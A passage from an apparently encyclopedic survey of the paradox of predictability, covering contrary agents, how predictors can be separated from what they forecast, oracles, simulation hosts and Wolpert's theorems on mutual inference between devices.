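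*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) supports this objection in a discussion of whether a computer could simulate the universe. Undecidable questions would prevent the simulation only if moving from one state of the universe to the next required answering one, and nobody has shown that any physical process can do this. In 1972 Richard Boyd suggested that the laws of nature might define a function that no computer can compute. Dorst answers that contrary devices also defeat predictors in the many possible worlds with computable laws.

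Gijsbers could respond with a version of Turing's argument that includes a deadline. Suppose a program correctly forecasts what every program will print by step n, and always finishes well before step n. Another program could then get its own text, run the forecasting program on it, and print something other than the forecast by step n. So a forecasting program that is always right must sometimes take about n steps or more.

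This version answers the point about finite time, but its conclusion is only that forecasting is slow. Gijsbers requires that the world be able to run the predictor's procedure, but the agent can defy the forecast only if the procedure also finishes before the agent acts. Lewis and Richardson thought Scriven had overlooked this condition. An agent that can carry out only 1,000 steps before it acts therefore can't defy the forecast of an external predictor whose procedure takes 5,000.

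Rummens replied to Gijsbers in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, which appeared online in 2022. According to Takács, Rummens emphasises that a prediction is a physical event, in which the predictor calculates a result and stores it in its memory or brain. He also dismisses the halting argument as an artificial piece of mathematics with no bearing on physical agents. That goes too far, because an ordinary computer can run a contrary program. But he is right that predictions are physical events, since they take time and have to happen before the action.

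Limits on computing power therefore matter only when the agent has to calculate the forecast rather than receive it. Ismael points out that even a solution to the halting problem would change nothing, because the agent could use the result as a reason to do something else. A predictor with such a solution would still have to press the red button or the green one.

### Causal position

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the fact that an embedded prediction is part of the chain of events it describes. To be correct, the prediction must match the event it predicts. Both are physical events, and the laws of nature may not allow them to match.

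P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans came close to this explanation in a 1970 article criticising Donald MacKay. Rummens and Cuypers credit them with a version of the equation P = f(P), but find their account cumbersome because its references to the agent's brain state obscure how simple and general the result is. Syrakos, however, calls the article the most accurate and clear analysis so far.

Syrakos explains the same idea with a row of five dominoes. Someone topples the first, and each one knocks over the next. The predictor has to say whether the last domino will fall by placing a heavy block in one of two slots beyond it. Using the near slot means "it will fall" but props the domino up, while using the far slot means "it will stand" but leaves room for the domino to fall.

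Everyone can see how the dominoes work, so the predictor isn't missing any information. But as with the lamp box, under the laws its signal can never match the outcome. Syrakos concludes that the predictor fails because it has to cause what makes its forecast false, not because there is something it hasn't found out.

Exchanging the meanings of the slots makes every forecast true, although the dominoes, the block and the laws stay the same. Syrakos therefore thinks it is misleading to blame a special "counterpredictive" device. In another of his examples, a student has to predict when a pencil will hit the ground after falling from a height of one metre. The student must indicate the number of seconds by holding the pencil for exactly that long before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so the response function is

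f(P) = P + 0.45.

No number equals itself plus 0.45, so there is no fixed point, even though a pencil has no tendency to defy anybody.

Syrakos argues that even a powerful computer couldn't solve the domino problem by being part of the system and simulating everything in it, including itself. The computer is in a sealed room with the dominoes and has a mechanical arm to move the block. It simulates events in order. To simulate the arm's movement, it needs to determine which slot the arm will move to, but that depends on the final result of the simulation, which it doesn't have yet.

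If the computer assumed that the last domino will fall, it would calculate that the arm puts the block in the near slot and the domino stands. If it then assumed that the domino will stand, it would calculate that the domino falls, and the results would alternate forever. Solving for every moment at once wouldn't help, because there is no solution. If the meanings of the slots were swapped, the computer would calculate whichever outcome it had assumed. Trey could therefore have the right laws, the right starting state and no errors in his calculations, and still have no forecast to give the device.

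Ismael also appeals to causal position. She says that every route from the predictor's information to the event passes through the forecast, so the predictor can't calculate the event without first settling what it will forecast. She uses the term "interference" for a forecast's effect on what it forecasts. In her later *Author Response to Commentaries*, she argues that any system representing the world from within will encounter interference, and that self-reference is its purest form. This part of her account passes the bystander test, because when the bystander presses the button, the predictor can calculate the result without going through its own forecast.

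### Self-prediction and the liar paradox

Takács thinks Rummens and Cuypers have missed a deeper problem, which is that no physical agent can predict itself. She adapts an argument of MacKay's in which a man called Peter uses a computer to predict his next decision from the state of his brain and the laws of nature. Reading the result tells him something new and so changes his brain, but the forecast was about his brain before he read it. If he recalculates to include this change, reading the new result changes his brain again. Takács argues that the same thing happens whenever an agent finds out about its predictor, because the two then form one system that has to predict itself.

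But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he was about to make tea and reads that he will make tea, he may well still make it. His response function then has a fixed point, and the forecast remains correct after he reads it. Failure of self-prediction isn't necessary for the paradox either, since the predictor in the default case knows what it will write and still fails. Takács has found a real difficulty for agents who try to foresee their own decisions, but it isn't the underlying cause of the lamp box's behaviour.

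Another suggestion is that the paradox is purely logical. In a signed review of Syrakos's article, Ehtibar Dzhafarov describes a demon who tries to predict whether he will move or stay still in exactly one hour. The demon knows he can go against any prediction he makes, which leads to what Dzhafarov calls "predictive paralysis". Dzhafarov says that, as far as the prediction is concerned, this is a variant of the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false.

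The comparison with the liar sentence is a good one, since P = not-P has the same form. But the liar sentence can't consistently be called either true or false, whereas the demon will either move or stay still. Ismael notes that in the paradox of predictability there is a delay between the forecast and the event, and a causal link replaces the logical one. Engineers can cut or change a causal link, so the form of the equation doesn't fully explain the failure. A full explanation must also include the wire from the button to the lamp, which makes the equation true of a particular box.

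Much of this literature is about free will. Takács argues that free will requires complete predictability to be impossible, because no predictor could calculate a free act. Rummens and Cuypers deny the connection, because machines can defy forecasts and people can freely do what others expect of them. But they suggest that people in a deterministic world have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. Ismael likewise holds that people can override any forecast that reaches them, even if determinism is true. Syrakos, who believes in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, thinks the paradox supports neither side. The lamp box supports his view of the paradox, because it needs only two crossed wires to defy a forecast.

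### Which explanation survives

A predictor that has to enter its forecast into the box must press one of two buttons, and each button lights the lamp that it doesn't predict. This would still be true if the predictor knew the total state of the world, had unlimited memory and could solve the halting problem. If a bystander presses the button instead, a child who has none of these powers but has watched the box for a minute can say which lamp will come on. The obstacle in this case is therefore the predictor's causal position, rather than its knowledge, size or computing power.

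Causal position alone doesn't make a forecast fail. The predictor of a compliant box also has to press a button that affects the lamp, yet it is always right. The explanation for the failure is therefore both that the forecast influences the event and that the response function has no fixed point.

When the agent has to calculate the forecast itself, the computing power of both sides still matters. A slower agent may be unable to finish the calculation in time to defy the forecast, even though it is in the same world as the predictor.

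The limits on knowledge and size apply to a more ambitious predictor, one that must foresee everything, as Laplace's intelligence had to. If such a predictor were part of the world, it would miss some events, such as a solar flare, and couldn't distinguish all the possible states of the whole world. It would have these problems even if nothing ever reacted to a forecast.

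## Which influences must be cut for a prediction to hold

The predictor fails on the lamp box because its forecast reaches the lamps through the buttons, and whichever colour it forecasts, the wiring makes the forecast wrong. Rewiring the box would solve the problem, but a predictor usually can't choose how the agent works. It may have more control over where its forecast goes, and a forecast that never reaches the box can't affect the lamps.

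### The constant-response condition

A response function f is constant if the agent does the same thing whatever the prediction is. There is then a single action a such that

f(P) = a for every P.

If f is constant, with value a, the condition for a correct forecast, P = f(P), becomes P = a, which has exactly one solution. The "always red" and "always green" boxes are constant in this sense.

If the response function is constant, a predictor's forecast can't make itself false. The forecast can still be wrong for reasons such as bad data or arithmetic mistakes, but the predictor can correct these errors because a doesn't change when the forecast does. With the contrary box, changing the forecast from red to green also changes the lamp.

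A forecast can be correct even if the agent's action depends on it, as the compliant box shows. But if the action doesn't depend on the forecast, the predictor can work out the action first and then make the forecast.

The condition also allows the predictor to affect the agent, even a great deal. Suppose a forecaster scans a voter's brain, and the scan takes so long that the voter misses his bus and never votes. The scan changes what he does, but it would do so whatever the forecast was. It changes the value of a but leaves f constant, so a forecaster who allows for the missed bus can be right. A forecast can defeat itself only through effects that vary with its content.

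In an example from Takács, a forecaster who knows everything relevant about a voter called Jacob writes a letter predicting that Jacob will vote for the Democrats. The forecaster mails the letter, and Jacob reads it only after voting. To test influences separately, suppose instead that the forecaster locks the letter in a safe until the polls close, and that Jacob would vote against any forecast he knew about. Whether the forecast holds then depends on which influences the safe blocks.

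### From the agent to the predictor

The forecaster needs information about Jacob, which can come from Jacob himself, his neighbours, or other things that share causes with his vote. Without any of it, the forecaster can only guess, and a coin toss between two parties would be right half the time.

This influence can make the forecast wrong when it gives Jacob control over the letter. Suppose he votes, opens the safe without reading what is inside, and puts in a letter naming the party he didn't vote for. His vote didn't depend on the forecast, so f is constant. But the letter depends on his vote, through P = not-A. With two options, this is the same equation as A = not-P, so the forecast is just as certain to be wrong.

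Jacob can also interfere before the forecaster makes a prediction. If he has decided to vote for the Democrats and knows that the forecaster relies on a questionnaire, he can fill it in as a Republican would. A forecaster who uses a brain scan is harder to mislead, because Jacob's plan to mislead is also in his brain.

Information should therefore flow from Jacob to the forecaster until the forecaster commits to a forecast, and Jacob should have no influence on the letter after that. The lock has to stop him from both reading and changing the letter.

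### From the forecast to the agent

The lamp box uses the forecast's influence on the agent. The obvious way for a forecast to influence Jacob is for him to read the letter. The safe prevents this, but a forecast can reach him in other ways.

Suppose the forecaster keeps the letter locked up but tells a Democratic campaign manager what it contains. The manager sends canvassers to Jacob's house only if the forecast is "Republican". Jacob isn't contrary this time, just open to persuasion. He means to vote Republican, but he will vote Democratic if the canvassers call. His response function is then

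f(Republican) = Democrat and f(Democrat) = Republican.

This is the contrary wiring, even though Jacob has never heard of the forecast and does not want to defy anyone. The canvassers and the manager are part of the wiring.

Ismael calls such effects indirect interference, which arises because a predictor is connected to the wider physical world. In Ismael's examples, published election forecasts influence who votes, and people trading stocks guide their behaviour by other people's predictions.

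Neither the forecast nor anything people do because of it can therefore be allowed to change Jacob's vote. Before the polls close, the forecaster can use the forecast to place a private bet or choose a cake for a party Jacob will attend that evening. Using it to decide who should talk to Jacob that afternoon is risky. Once he has voted, he can read the letter in the safe, because his reaction can no longer change his vote.

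### The agent's own calculation

Locking the forecast in a safe doesn't help if Jacob can work it out himself. He may have the forecaster's program and data and enough time to compute the forecast from them, as in Scriven's version of the puzzle. He then knows the forecast and votes the other way without opening the safe.

Two hypothetical changes distinguish this influence from the previous one. If somebody secretly swaps the letter for one that names the other party, Jacob's vote stays the same, so the letter has no physical influence on him. If instead the program itself gives the opposite result, Jacob's copy of it does too, and his vote changes. A separation has to keep his vote the same under both changes, but sealing the letter guarantees this only under the swap.

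Rummens and Cuypers trace the agent's calculation of the forecast to a "common causal history". Jacob must have learned something about the forecaster's methods earlier, perhaps before the letter existed, so locking the letter away doesn't stop him from calculating the forecast. The forecaster can instead use data that Jacob doesn't have, such as a scan of his brain. The forecaster can also use a calculation that Jacob couldn't finish until Thursday, if the vote is on Tuesday. Choosing the forecast with secret random numbers would hide it from him as well, but relying more on those numbers would make the forecast depend less on Jacob.

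A predictor can still predict a system that has found out about it, though Popper claimed otherwise and Takács agrees with him. Jacob may know that a letter about him is in a safe across town without knowing which party it names. The knowledge may make him anxious or stubborn, but like the missed bus, it has the same effect whichever letter is there. The separation ends once Jacob's information depends on whether the letter is Democratic or Republican.

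### Moving the predictor or changing the subject

Keeping the predictor and agent apart can mean two things. One proposal is to put the predictor, or at least its forecast, where the agent can't reach it. The forecast in the safe is out of Jacob's reach, but it is still about what he will choose.

The other proposal lets everybody read the forecasts but limits them to things the agent can't affect. Rummens and Cuypers use the example of Jupiter's orbit. Astronomers can publish the planet's position for next March, and a reader who wants to prove them wrong can't change it. The response function is therefore constant, and neither a safe nor secrecy about the program is necessary.

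Under this restriction, a predictor can forecast only what the agent can't affect, which excludes the agent's choices. If Jacob has just stepped off a diving board, a friend can safely shout that he will be in the water within two seconds, because Jacob can no longer prevent it. But the restriction rules out forecasting which way Jacob will vote, because his vote is up to him.

Ismael says that people can all but ignore the effects of their forecasts when they predict the tides in New Zealand, the history of the cosmos or the winner of an Oscar, but that such effects are extremely disruptive in social life. The Oscar is a doubtful example, because a prominent forecast published while the academy's members are still voting might affect the result, even though a viewer's guess at home wouldn't. Whether a forecast can affect an event depends on who hears it and when, as well as on the kind of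 event.

The two proposals protect different forecasts, and neither can replace the other. A locked letter predicting Jacob's vote is no longer reliable if someone publishes it, and a table of Jupiter's positions doesn't help anyone predict how Jacob will vote.

### Popper's one-way membrane

Rummens and Cuypers think that physics makes both kinds of separation imperfect. Gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, so a predictor's workings inevitably affect the system it predicts. They argue that prediction from inside the world is still possible because predictors can often discount their own influence or shield the system from it, though never completely.

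Complete separation would require what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information about the system reach the predictor but let no influence pass back. MacKay assumes something like this in a thought experiment in which a computer receives all the relevant facts about a person's brain "without disturbing it" (quoted in Takács). Rummens and Cuypers hold that such a membrane can't physically exist, and that only a predictor outside the universe could be completely uncoupled from the agent.

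Quantum theory limits what observers can measure together, but the deterministic worlds in this debate are usually classical. Theurel (2021), in *Incompatible observables in classical physics*, argues that physicists over-idealise when they assume, as they generally have, that a sufficiently careful observer in a classical world could measure anything without disturbing it.

In his model, a measuring device has a pointer Y, and the observer wants it to record some quantity X of an object. To move the pointer, the device has to interact with the object for a moment. The simplest suitable interaction has an energy proportional to

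k · X · Z,

where k is the strength of the interaction and Z is the pointer's partner quantity, related to Y as momentum is to position. The equations of motion then have two consequences. The pointer moves by an amount proportional to kX, which is the reading the observer wants. The object also receives a kick proportional to kZ.

If the observer knew the starting values of Y and Z exactly, the reading would be perfect and the observer could correct for the kick. But a device at any temperature above absolute zero has some thermal jitter, so both values are uncertain, by amounts ΔY and ΔZ. The error in the reading is about ΔY/k and the uncertainty in the kick is about kΔZ. A stronger interaction makes the reading more precise and the kick less certain, and a weaker one does the reverse. Multiplying the two gives

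(ΔY/k) × (kΔZ) = ΔY ΔZ,

which doesn't depend on k at all. Cooling the device makes the product smaller, but it would vanish only at absolute zero, and the third law of thermodynamics says that no device can get there.

The kick from measuring a ball's position changes the ball's momentum by an uncertain amount but leaves its position at that moment unchanged. A forecaster needs to know both to predict where the ball will be later. Theurel also checks a second model of measurement, which a physicist had designed to get around the corresponding quantum limit, and finds that its classical version obeys the same relation. He leaves open whether every possible way of measuring does.

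Theurel's result supports Rummens and Cuypers's doubts about the membrane, but a predictor can do without one. The kick comes before the forecast, and its size depends on the jitter in the device, so it doesn't make Jacob more likely to vote Republican in response to a letter that names the Democrats. It does make the forecast less accurate. Keeping the forecast from defeating itself requires only that nothing passing back to the agent depends on what the forecast says, though perfect prediction may require a perfect membrane.

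### When approximate separation is enough

How much remaining influence is acceptable depends on what is being forecast. Suppose a quantity would be x if the forecast had no influence on it, and that the forecast's influence can change the quantity by at most ε. A predictor that ignores its own influence and forecasts x will be wrong by at most ε.

For Jupiter, ε is tiny. Even at its closest to Earth, the planet would be shifted by the gravity of a 100-kilogram computer by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton in a year. Most of that shift would be the same whatever the computer printed, so the part that depends on the content of the forecast is even smaller.

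Jacob's vote is a choice between two options, so a small influence either switches it or leaves it exactly the same. Which of these happens depends on how close he is to changing his mind. If it would take a long conversation to move him, the faint warmth of a computer in the next street makes no difference, and f is exactly constant even though the physical separation is only approximate. The same principle applies to Dorst's device that lights its green lamp whenever a lever is anywhere within a certain range. But if Jacob is perfectly balanced between the parties, almost anything could change his vote.

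Small influences can also grow. A disturbance that starts at 10⁻²⁰ of the size needed to change an outcome and doubles every hour will be large enough after about 66 hours, so it could affect next week's forecast but not tomorrow's. Such growth often ruins a forecast for other reasons at about the same time. Syrakos notes that weather forecasts stop being useful after about two weeks because small errors in the data grow exponentially. Heat from the forecasters' computers might eventually change the weather too, but by then the forecast would already be useless.

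A contrary agent is a more serious problem than chaotic weather because it can amplify the influence that the predictor wants to suppress. If the printer makes a slightly different noise for "Democrat" than for "Republican", most voters won't notice, but Jacob might put a microphone against the wall. A safe that is good enough for an agent with no interest in the forecast can therefore be useless against one who is looking for it. The shielding has to beat the best detector the agent has, however weak the influence usually is.

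It also matters whether the predictor has to be certain or only reliable. Suppose a forecaster is right about 99 per cent of voters who don't know the forecast, and that the forecast leaks to 5 per cent of all voters, who then do the opposite. If the leaks are unrelated to the other errors, the forecaster is right in 0.95 × 0.99 of cases, or about 94 per cent. That is far better than chance, but even one such leak would rule out certainty.

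Distance can make the separation between a forecast and an action exact rather than approximate. Gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, but their effects travel no faster than light. Suppose Mars is ten light-minutes away, and a predictor on Earth commits at noon to a forecast of what somebody on Mars will do at 12:05. No effect of the forecast can reach Mars before 12:10, so the forecast cannot physically influence the action.

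This exact separation also leaves the predictor with old information. The latest news from Mars that it can use at noon left at 11:50, 15 minutes before the action, and a lot can happen to a person in that time. Distance also doesn't undo the effects of the predictor's earlier dealings with Mars, or stop an agent there who has a copy of the program from calculating the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers are right that no predictor inside the universe is permanently isolated from everything else. But a particular forecast can be completely cut off from a particular action for a few minutes, which may be long enough.

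### A predictor outside the universe

The most complete separation puts the predictor outside the universe. Rummens and Cuypers argue that nobody could defy such a predictor, and they base their proof on what an agent would have to calculate to do so.

An agent who knows enough about the starting state of the world can work out an embedded predictor's forecast from P = g(U₀). The external predictor's forecast, P*, isn't an event in the world, so there is no corresponding equation for it. All the agent has to go on is that P* correctly describes its action:

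P* = A, where A = h(U₀).

To find out P*, the agent would therefore have to find out its own action. If it then did the opposite of P*, it would satisfy

A = not-P* = not-A.

No agent can do the opposite of what the external predictor forecasts, because the forecast P* always matches the agent's actual action A, and no action is its own opposite. If Jacob changes his mind in the polling booth to outwit the predictor, P* is a forecast of the vote he casts after changing it. An agent who wanted to obey P* would only have to satisfy A = A, which is true of any action.

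Gijsbers objected that an agent could run the external predictor's procedure and defy the result. But Jacob can do this only if the procedure finishes before he votes, and the external predictor has no deadline in Jacob's world. Its simulation can reach the vote long after Jacob has given up on his own simulation and voted, and the forecast is still correct.

Dorst describes the external intelligence as "watching it play out", with information flowing out of the world and nothing flowing in. Rummens and Cuypers think no predictor in the world can have this one-way flow. Because nothing flows in, the external intelligence is no use to anyone in the world. If it dropped a note into the polling station, the note would be a physical event, and a correct forecast would again have to satisfy P = f(P).

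In a commentary on Ismael, the physicist Carlo Rovelli calls the idea of disembodied knowledge in a separate realm misleading. His complaint is fair if somebody uses the external predictor to model how real people or machines know things. But Rummens and Cuypers use the external predictor only to show that the facts can settle an action even when nobody in the world can state it correctly in advance.

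### The host of a simulation

A computer that runs a simulated world comes closer to an external predictor that someone could build. *Research Note*, an online text about the puzzle, defines a predictor as embedded in a timeline if its predictions are events within that timeline. On this definition, a predictor can be embedded in one timeline and external to another. The computer's forecasts are events in the host's world but not in the simulation.

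Suppose the simulation is deterministic and contains an agent called Alice, who is about to turn left or right at a junction. The host pauses the simulation, runs a copy ahead from the same state and sees the copy of Alice turn left. When the host resumes the original, Alice also turns left as long as the original gets the same inputs as the copy, because both follow the same rules from the same state. The host can take any amount of time to run the copy, because no time passes for Alice while the original is paused.

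The host also has something very like Popper's membrane. Reading a computer's memory slightly disturbs the electronics, as we would expect from Theurel's argument. But memory is digital, so a small change in voltage leaves each 0 a 0 and each 1 a 1. Alice's world consists of these digits, so reading them can leave her world exactly as it was, even though the separation is only approximate in the host's physics.

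The separation ends if the host writes "You will turn left" on a wall at the junction. Syrakos's analysis of what he calls an external demon explains why the host's calculation no longer applies. The starting state and the laws determine how a system develops when nobody interferes with it. If somebody does, the result also depends on the interference. The host calculated what Alice would do if the wall were blank, so the forecast leaves out any effect the message has on her.

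Syrakos also gives a small mathematical version. A quantity x satisfies

x − 1 = 0,

so x is 1. The rules then require the solver to report the answer by putting it into the equation as a new term:

x − 1 = x_p,

where x_p is the reported value. Reporting 1 makes x equal to 2, and reporting 2 makes it 3. The response function is f(P) = P + 1, which has no fixed point. The original answer was correct for the original equation, and the act of reporting it replaced that equation with another.

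The host can run a new copy of Alice's world that includes the writing on the wall. If Alice is contrary, she turns right after reading "left" and left after reading "right". The host now knows exactly what she will do in response to either message, but whichever one it writes will be false.

The host can end the separation without telling Alice anything. If the advance run shows Alice turning left into the path of a simulated lorry, the host may close the road on the left. Alice then turns right, and the forecast is false because the host used it to change her world. A colleague who hears the forecast and has access to the keyboard can do the same. To keep the forecast accurate, the host has to control every input to the simulation, including inputs from people who don't think of themselves as announcing the forecast.

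Syrakos applies the point to himself by imagining a computer that simulates his whole body and predicts that he will go to the fridge in two minutes. On learning this, he stays in his chair for an hour. The simulation correctly predicted what he would have done without seeing its result, but it left out the influence of seeing it. He isn't inside the computer as Alice is, but the forecast fails for the same reason.

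### A computer with a halting oracle

A predictor can also be out of an agent's reach because the agent lacks the computing power to work out the predictor's forecasts. The clearest example is a hypothetical component that Turing described in 1939, called an oracle, which gives a computer the answers to a problem that no program can solve, such as the halting problem. A halting oracle correctly answers whether any ordinary program, meaning one without access to the oracle, will halt on a given input.

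A computer with a halting oracle can correctly predict the output of every ordinary program in finite time. It first uses the oracle to check whether the program halts. If the program halts, the computer runs it and reports the output; otherwise, it predicts that the program will run forever.

An ordinary program can't make these forecasts false by calculating them. If a program correctly calculated the forecast about itself and then did the opposite, the forecast would be false. Forecasts made with the oracle are never false, so any program written to do this must either fail to finish its calculation or get the wrong answer. Gijsbers's argument doesn't apply, because it requires the agent's world to be able to run the predictor's procedure, and a world with only ordinary computers can't.

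This protection disappears when the agent has the same oracle. Suppose the computer had a program G that correctly forecasts whether any program will halt, including programs that consult the oracle. Following Turing's halting argument, somebody could write a program C that uses G to forecast whether C itself will halt and then does the opposite. C may consult the oracle when it runs G, but G has to be right about such programs too, so G can't exist. A more powerful oracle could determine whether any program that uses the halting oracle will halt, but it couldn't do this for every program that uses the more powerful oracle, and the same holds at every further level.

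Nobody knows of a physical process that could serve as a halting oracle. Real forecasters have to rely on weaker advantages, such as a faster computer or data the agent has never seen, and they lose these advantages when the agent gets the same computer or data.

Even a real oracle would protect a forecast only from being calculated. A predictor with an oracle is still wrong every time it must enter its forecast into the lamp box, so it needs a locked safe as much as Jacob's forecaster does.

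## Why two independent devices cannot both predict each other without fail

The agent being predicted may also be a predictor, with a forecast about its own predictor. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that the two can't both always be right, even if each forecast is sealed in a safe where the other can't see it, provided that the question each one has to answer doesn't restrict the question for the other.

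His proof applies to anything that gives yes-or-no answers about the world it belongs to, whether by predicting, observing or remembering. It doesn't require a contrary agent or a revealed prediction.

### Histories, set-ups and conclusions

Let U be the set of all histories of the world that obey the laws of physics. Each history u describes everything that happens at every time. Even if the laws are deterministic, U contains many histories, because the world could have started in many different states.

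Suppose that at ten o'clock a forecaster called Ruth considers a yes-or-no question about the noon weather, and at eleven she answers it. The history u determines her set-up, X(u), which consists of the question she considers and what she types into her computer. It also determines her answer, which is called her conclusion, Y(u). Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device. The only requirement is that the conclusion is yes in some histories and no in others.

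The noon weather depends on the history too, so we can write it as Γ(u), with the values sun, cloud and rain. A device weakly infers Γ if for every value γ it has a set-up x such that, in every history where X(u) = x,

Y(u) = yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

Ruth therefore needs one set-up that guarantees the right answer to "Will it be sunny?", another for "Will it be cloudy?" and a third for "Will it rain?". Her answer has to be right in every history that contains the set-up, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

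Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories.

| History | Set-up | Conclusion | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Set-up 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the conclusion correctly answers "Is the quantity 1?" Set-up 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" correctly answers "Is the quantity 2?" The device therefore infers the quantity, although with set-up 2 it could only have answered "no".

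As the example shows, weak inference is a low standard. A device can meet it even if it is right by accident or has no information about which question it is answering. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that can't meet this standard can't meet a stricter one either.

If the quantity is another device's conclusion, the predicting device must be able to answer two questions: "Is it yes?" and "Is it no?" The proofs depend on the second question, though it may look redundant because anybody who can answer the first can answer the second by saying the opposite. Wolpert defends the requirement on the grounds that a scientist who has really observed something could answer either question about it.

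### The question that each device gets wrong

No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a set-up that guarantees the right answer to "Is your conclusion no?" In every history with that set-up, the conclusion would be yes if and only if it was no:

Y = not-Y.

This is essentially the lamp box's equation, but here nobody has built anything to defy the device.

The question can also be put as one about the future state of the world, so it isn't just a trick of wording. In Wolpert's example, V′ is the set of states at noon that the laws of physics produce from all the possible states in which Laplace is thinking "yes" at eleven o'clock. At ten o'clock, somebody asks Laplace whether the world will be outside V′ at noon. If different states never lead to the same state, the world will be outside V′ exactly when Laplace isn't thinking "yes" at eleven. Either answer he gives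 at eleven, "yes" or "no", is therefore wrong.

*Laplace's Demon* (2014) compares this proof with a shorter one by Josef Rukavicka, which relies on a person who hears a forecast and defies it. In the longer proof, Laplace can keep his conclusion to himself and still be wrong.

The proof doesn't depend on any particular law of physics, so chaos, quantum uncertainty and the speed of light play no part in it. It also doesn't depend on how the device reaches its conclusion, so even a halting oracle wouldn't help. Nor does it involve time. It applies equally to conclusions reached after the event, which means that memory and observation can't be infallible about everything either. Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, an earlier version of the theory, adds that the result still holds when the computer includes human beings or starts with the correct answer in its input.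 A person could be shown the correct answer, but adopting it as their conclusion would make it wrong.

Wolpert argues that Laplace would still make errors if he had help from a second intelligence that specialises in the questions he gets wrong, and an overseer who decides which of them should answer. Laplace and his helpers would form a single device with its own final conclusion, so there would also be a question that this device gets wrong.

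However, each device has a different question it cannot answer, and someone else may find that question easy. Ruth could watch Laplace and correctly report what he had concluded. This suggests that two predictors might each be able to answer the question the other cannot.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are distinguishable if, for every set-up x₁ of the first and every set-up x₂ of the second, some history in U contains both. The set-up of one device then does not restrict the set-up of the other.

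Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Suppose that they could.

1. The first device has a set-up p that always correctly answers "Is the second device's conclusion no?" In every history with p, Y₁ = not-Y₂.
2. The second device has a set-up q that always correctly answers "Is the first device's conclusion yes?" In every history with q, Y₂ = Y₁.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both p and q. In that history, Y₁ = not-Y₂ = not-Y₁, which is impossible.

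The contradiction is easier to see with two people. Somebody asks Ruth whether Sam will answer no, and asks Sam whether Ruth will answer yes. They answer at the same time.

| Ruth's answer | Sam's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Sam |
| yes | no | Ruth |
| no | yes | Ruth |
| no | no | Sam |

Whatever they answer, exactly one of them is right. Greater intelligence or better information could change which one is right, but couldn't make both right.

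The theorem does allow one device to infer the other. Wolpert illustrates this with a rectangular grid in which each position represents a history and holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's set-up is the row, and its conclusion is the direction of the purple particle. The yellow device's set-up is the column, and its conclusion is the direction of the yellow particle. The purple device infers the yellow one if the two particles point the same way all along one row and opposite ways all along another. To infer the purple device, the yellow one would need a column where the particles always point the same way. But that column would cross the row where they always point opposite ways, and the pair at the crossing can't point both the same way and opposite ways.

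The theorem also applies to the lamp box. Suppose a switch makes the box's wiring compliant or contrary. The box's set-up is the switch position, and its conclusion is the lamp's color, with red for yes and green for no. The predictor likewise presses the red button for yes and the green button for no. With compliant wiring, the lamp correctly answers "Did the predictor conclude yes?" With contrary wiring, it correctly answers "Did the predictor conclude no?", since a contrary agent has to read a forecast correctly to defy it. The box therefore infers the predictor. If the predictor's set-up leaves the switch free, the theorem implies that the predictor can't infer the box.

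In any group of devices where every two are distinguishable, at most one can infer all the others. The online magazine Plus quotes Wolpert's joking version: "There cannot be two gods, both of which can perfectly observe everything". Wolpert also applies the result to free will, in the limited sense that the set-ups of other devices don't restrict one's own. Even a scientist who picked questions by rolling dice would have free will in this sense. Two scientists who have it can't both predict, remember or observe each other with guaranteed accuracy. The same limit applies to control, which the theory treats as a special case of inference.

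### Devices with linked set-ups

Two devices can infer each other if they aren't distinguishable. An example is a world with only four possible histories, where + means yes and − means no.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a′ | + | + |
| a | a′ | − | − |
| b | b′ | + | − |
| b | b′ | − | + |

Whenever the first device has set-up a, the two conclusions agree, so it correctly answers "Is the other conclusion yes?" Whenever it has set-up b, they differ, so it correctly answers "Is the other conclusion no?" The first device therefore infers the second, and the second infers the first in the same way, using a′ and b′. The theorem's proof doesn't apply because it requires a history that combines a with b′, or b with a′, and this world has no such history.

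Suppose the operator of the lamp box with a switch has a single lever that sets both the wiring and the predictor's question. In one position, the wiring is compliant and the question is "Will the red lamp light?" If the predictor presses red for yes, the red lamp lights, and if it presses green for no, the green lamp lights. In the other position, the wiring is contrary and the question is "Will the green lamp light?" Pressing red for yes now lights the green lamp, and pressing green for no lights the red one. The predictor is right every time, even though the box responds to its answer and the wiring is sometimes contrary.

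The predictor succeeds because a single lever sets both the question and the wiring. If the operator replaces the lever with two separate controls, somebody can set the wiring to contrary and ask about the red lamp, and then the predictor must be wrong. In the theorem, two devices are independent if any question can be combined with any wiring, whether or not the devices influence each other. With the lever, the predictor can infer the box even though its buttons cause the lamps to light.

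Two devices can have linked set-ups even if they never interact. A printer could produce pairs of sealed envelopes, each containing a question about the other envelope and an answer to it, and post the two to different continents. If the printer follows the table of four histories, each envelope will always contain the right answer about the other. Wolpert says that when two devices aren't distinguishable, one set-up partly "controls" the other, but here the link comes from the envelopes' shared origin, and neither envelope controls the other.

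He also proves in general that if every set-up of either device is forced by some set-up of the other, then the two set-ups are the same variable under different names, as a and a′ are here. In that case, if one device infers the other, the second also infers the first.

With three devices, making every pair distinguishable doesn't rule out a circle of correct predictions. Suppose Ruth forecasts Sam's answer, Sam forecasts Tom's, and Tom forecasts Ruth's. Each is asked either "Will the answer be yes?" or "Will the answer be no?" To be right, anyone asked the "no" question must give the opposite of the answer they are forecasting. If the number of "no" questions is always even, the reversals cancel out and all three can be right. Any two of them can still get any combination of questions, because the third question can make the number even. Wolpert proves that such circles can exist, but that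 no circle of any length can exist if every combination of the devices' set-ups is possible.

### How often two devices must fail

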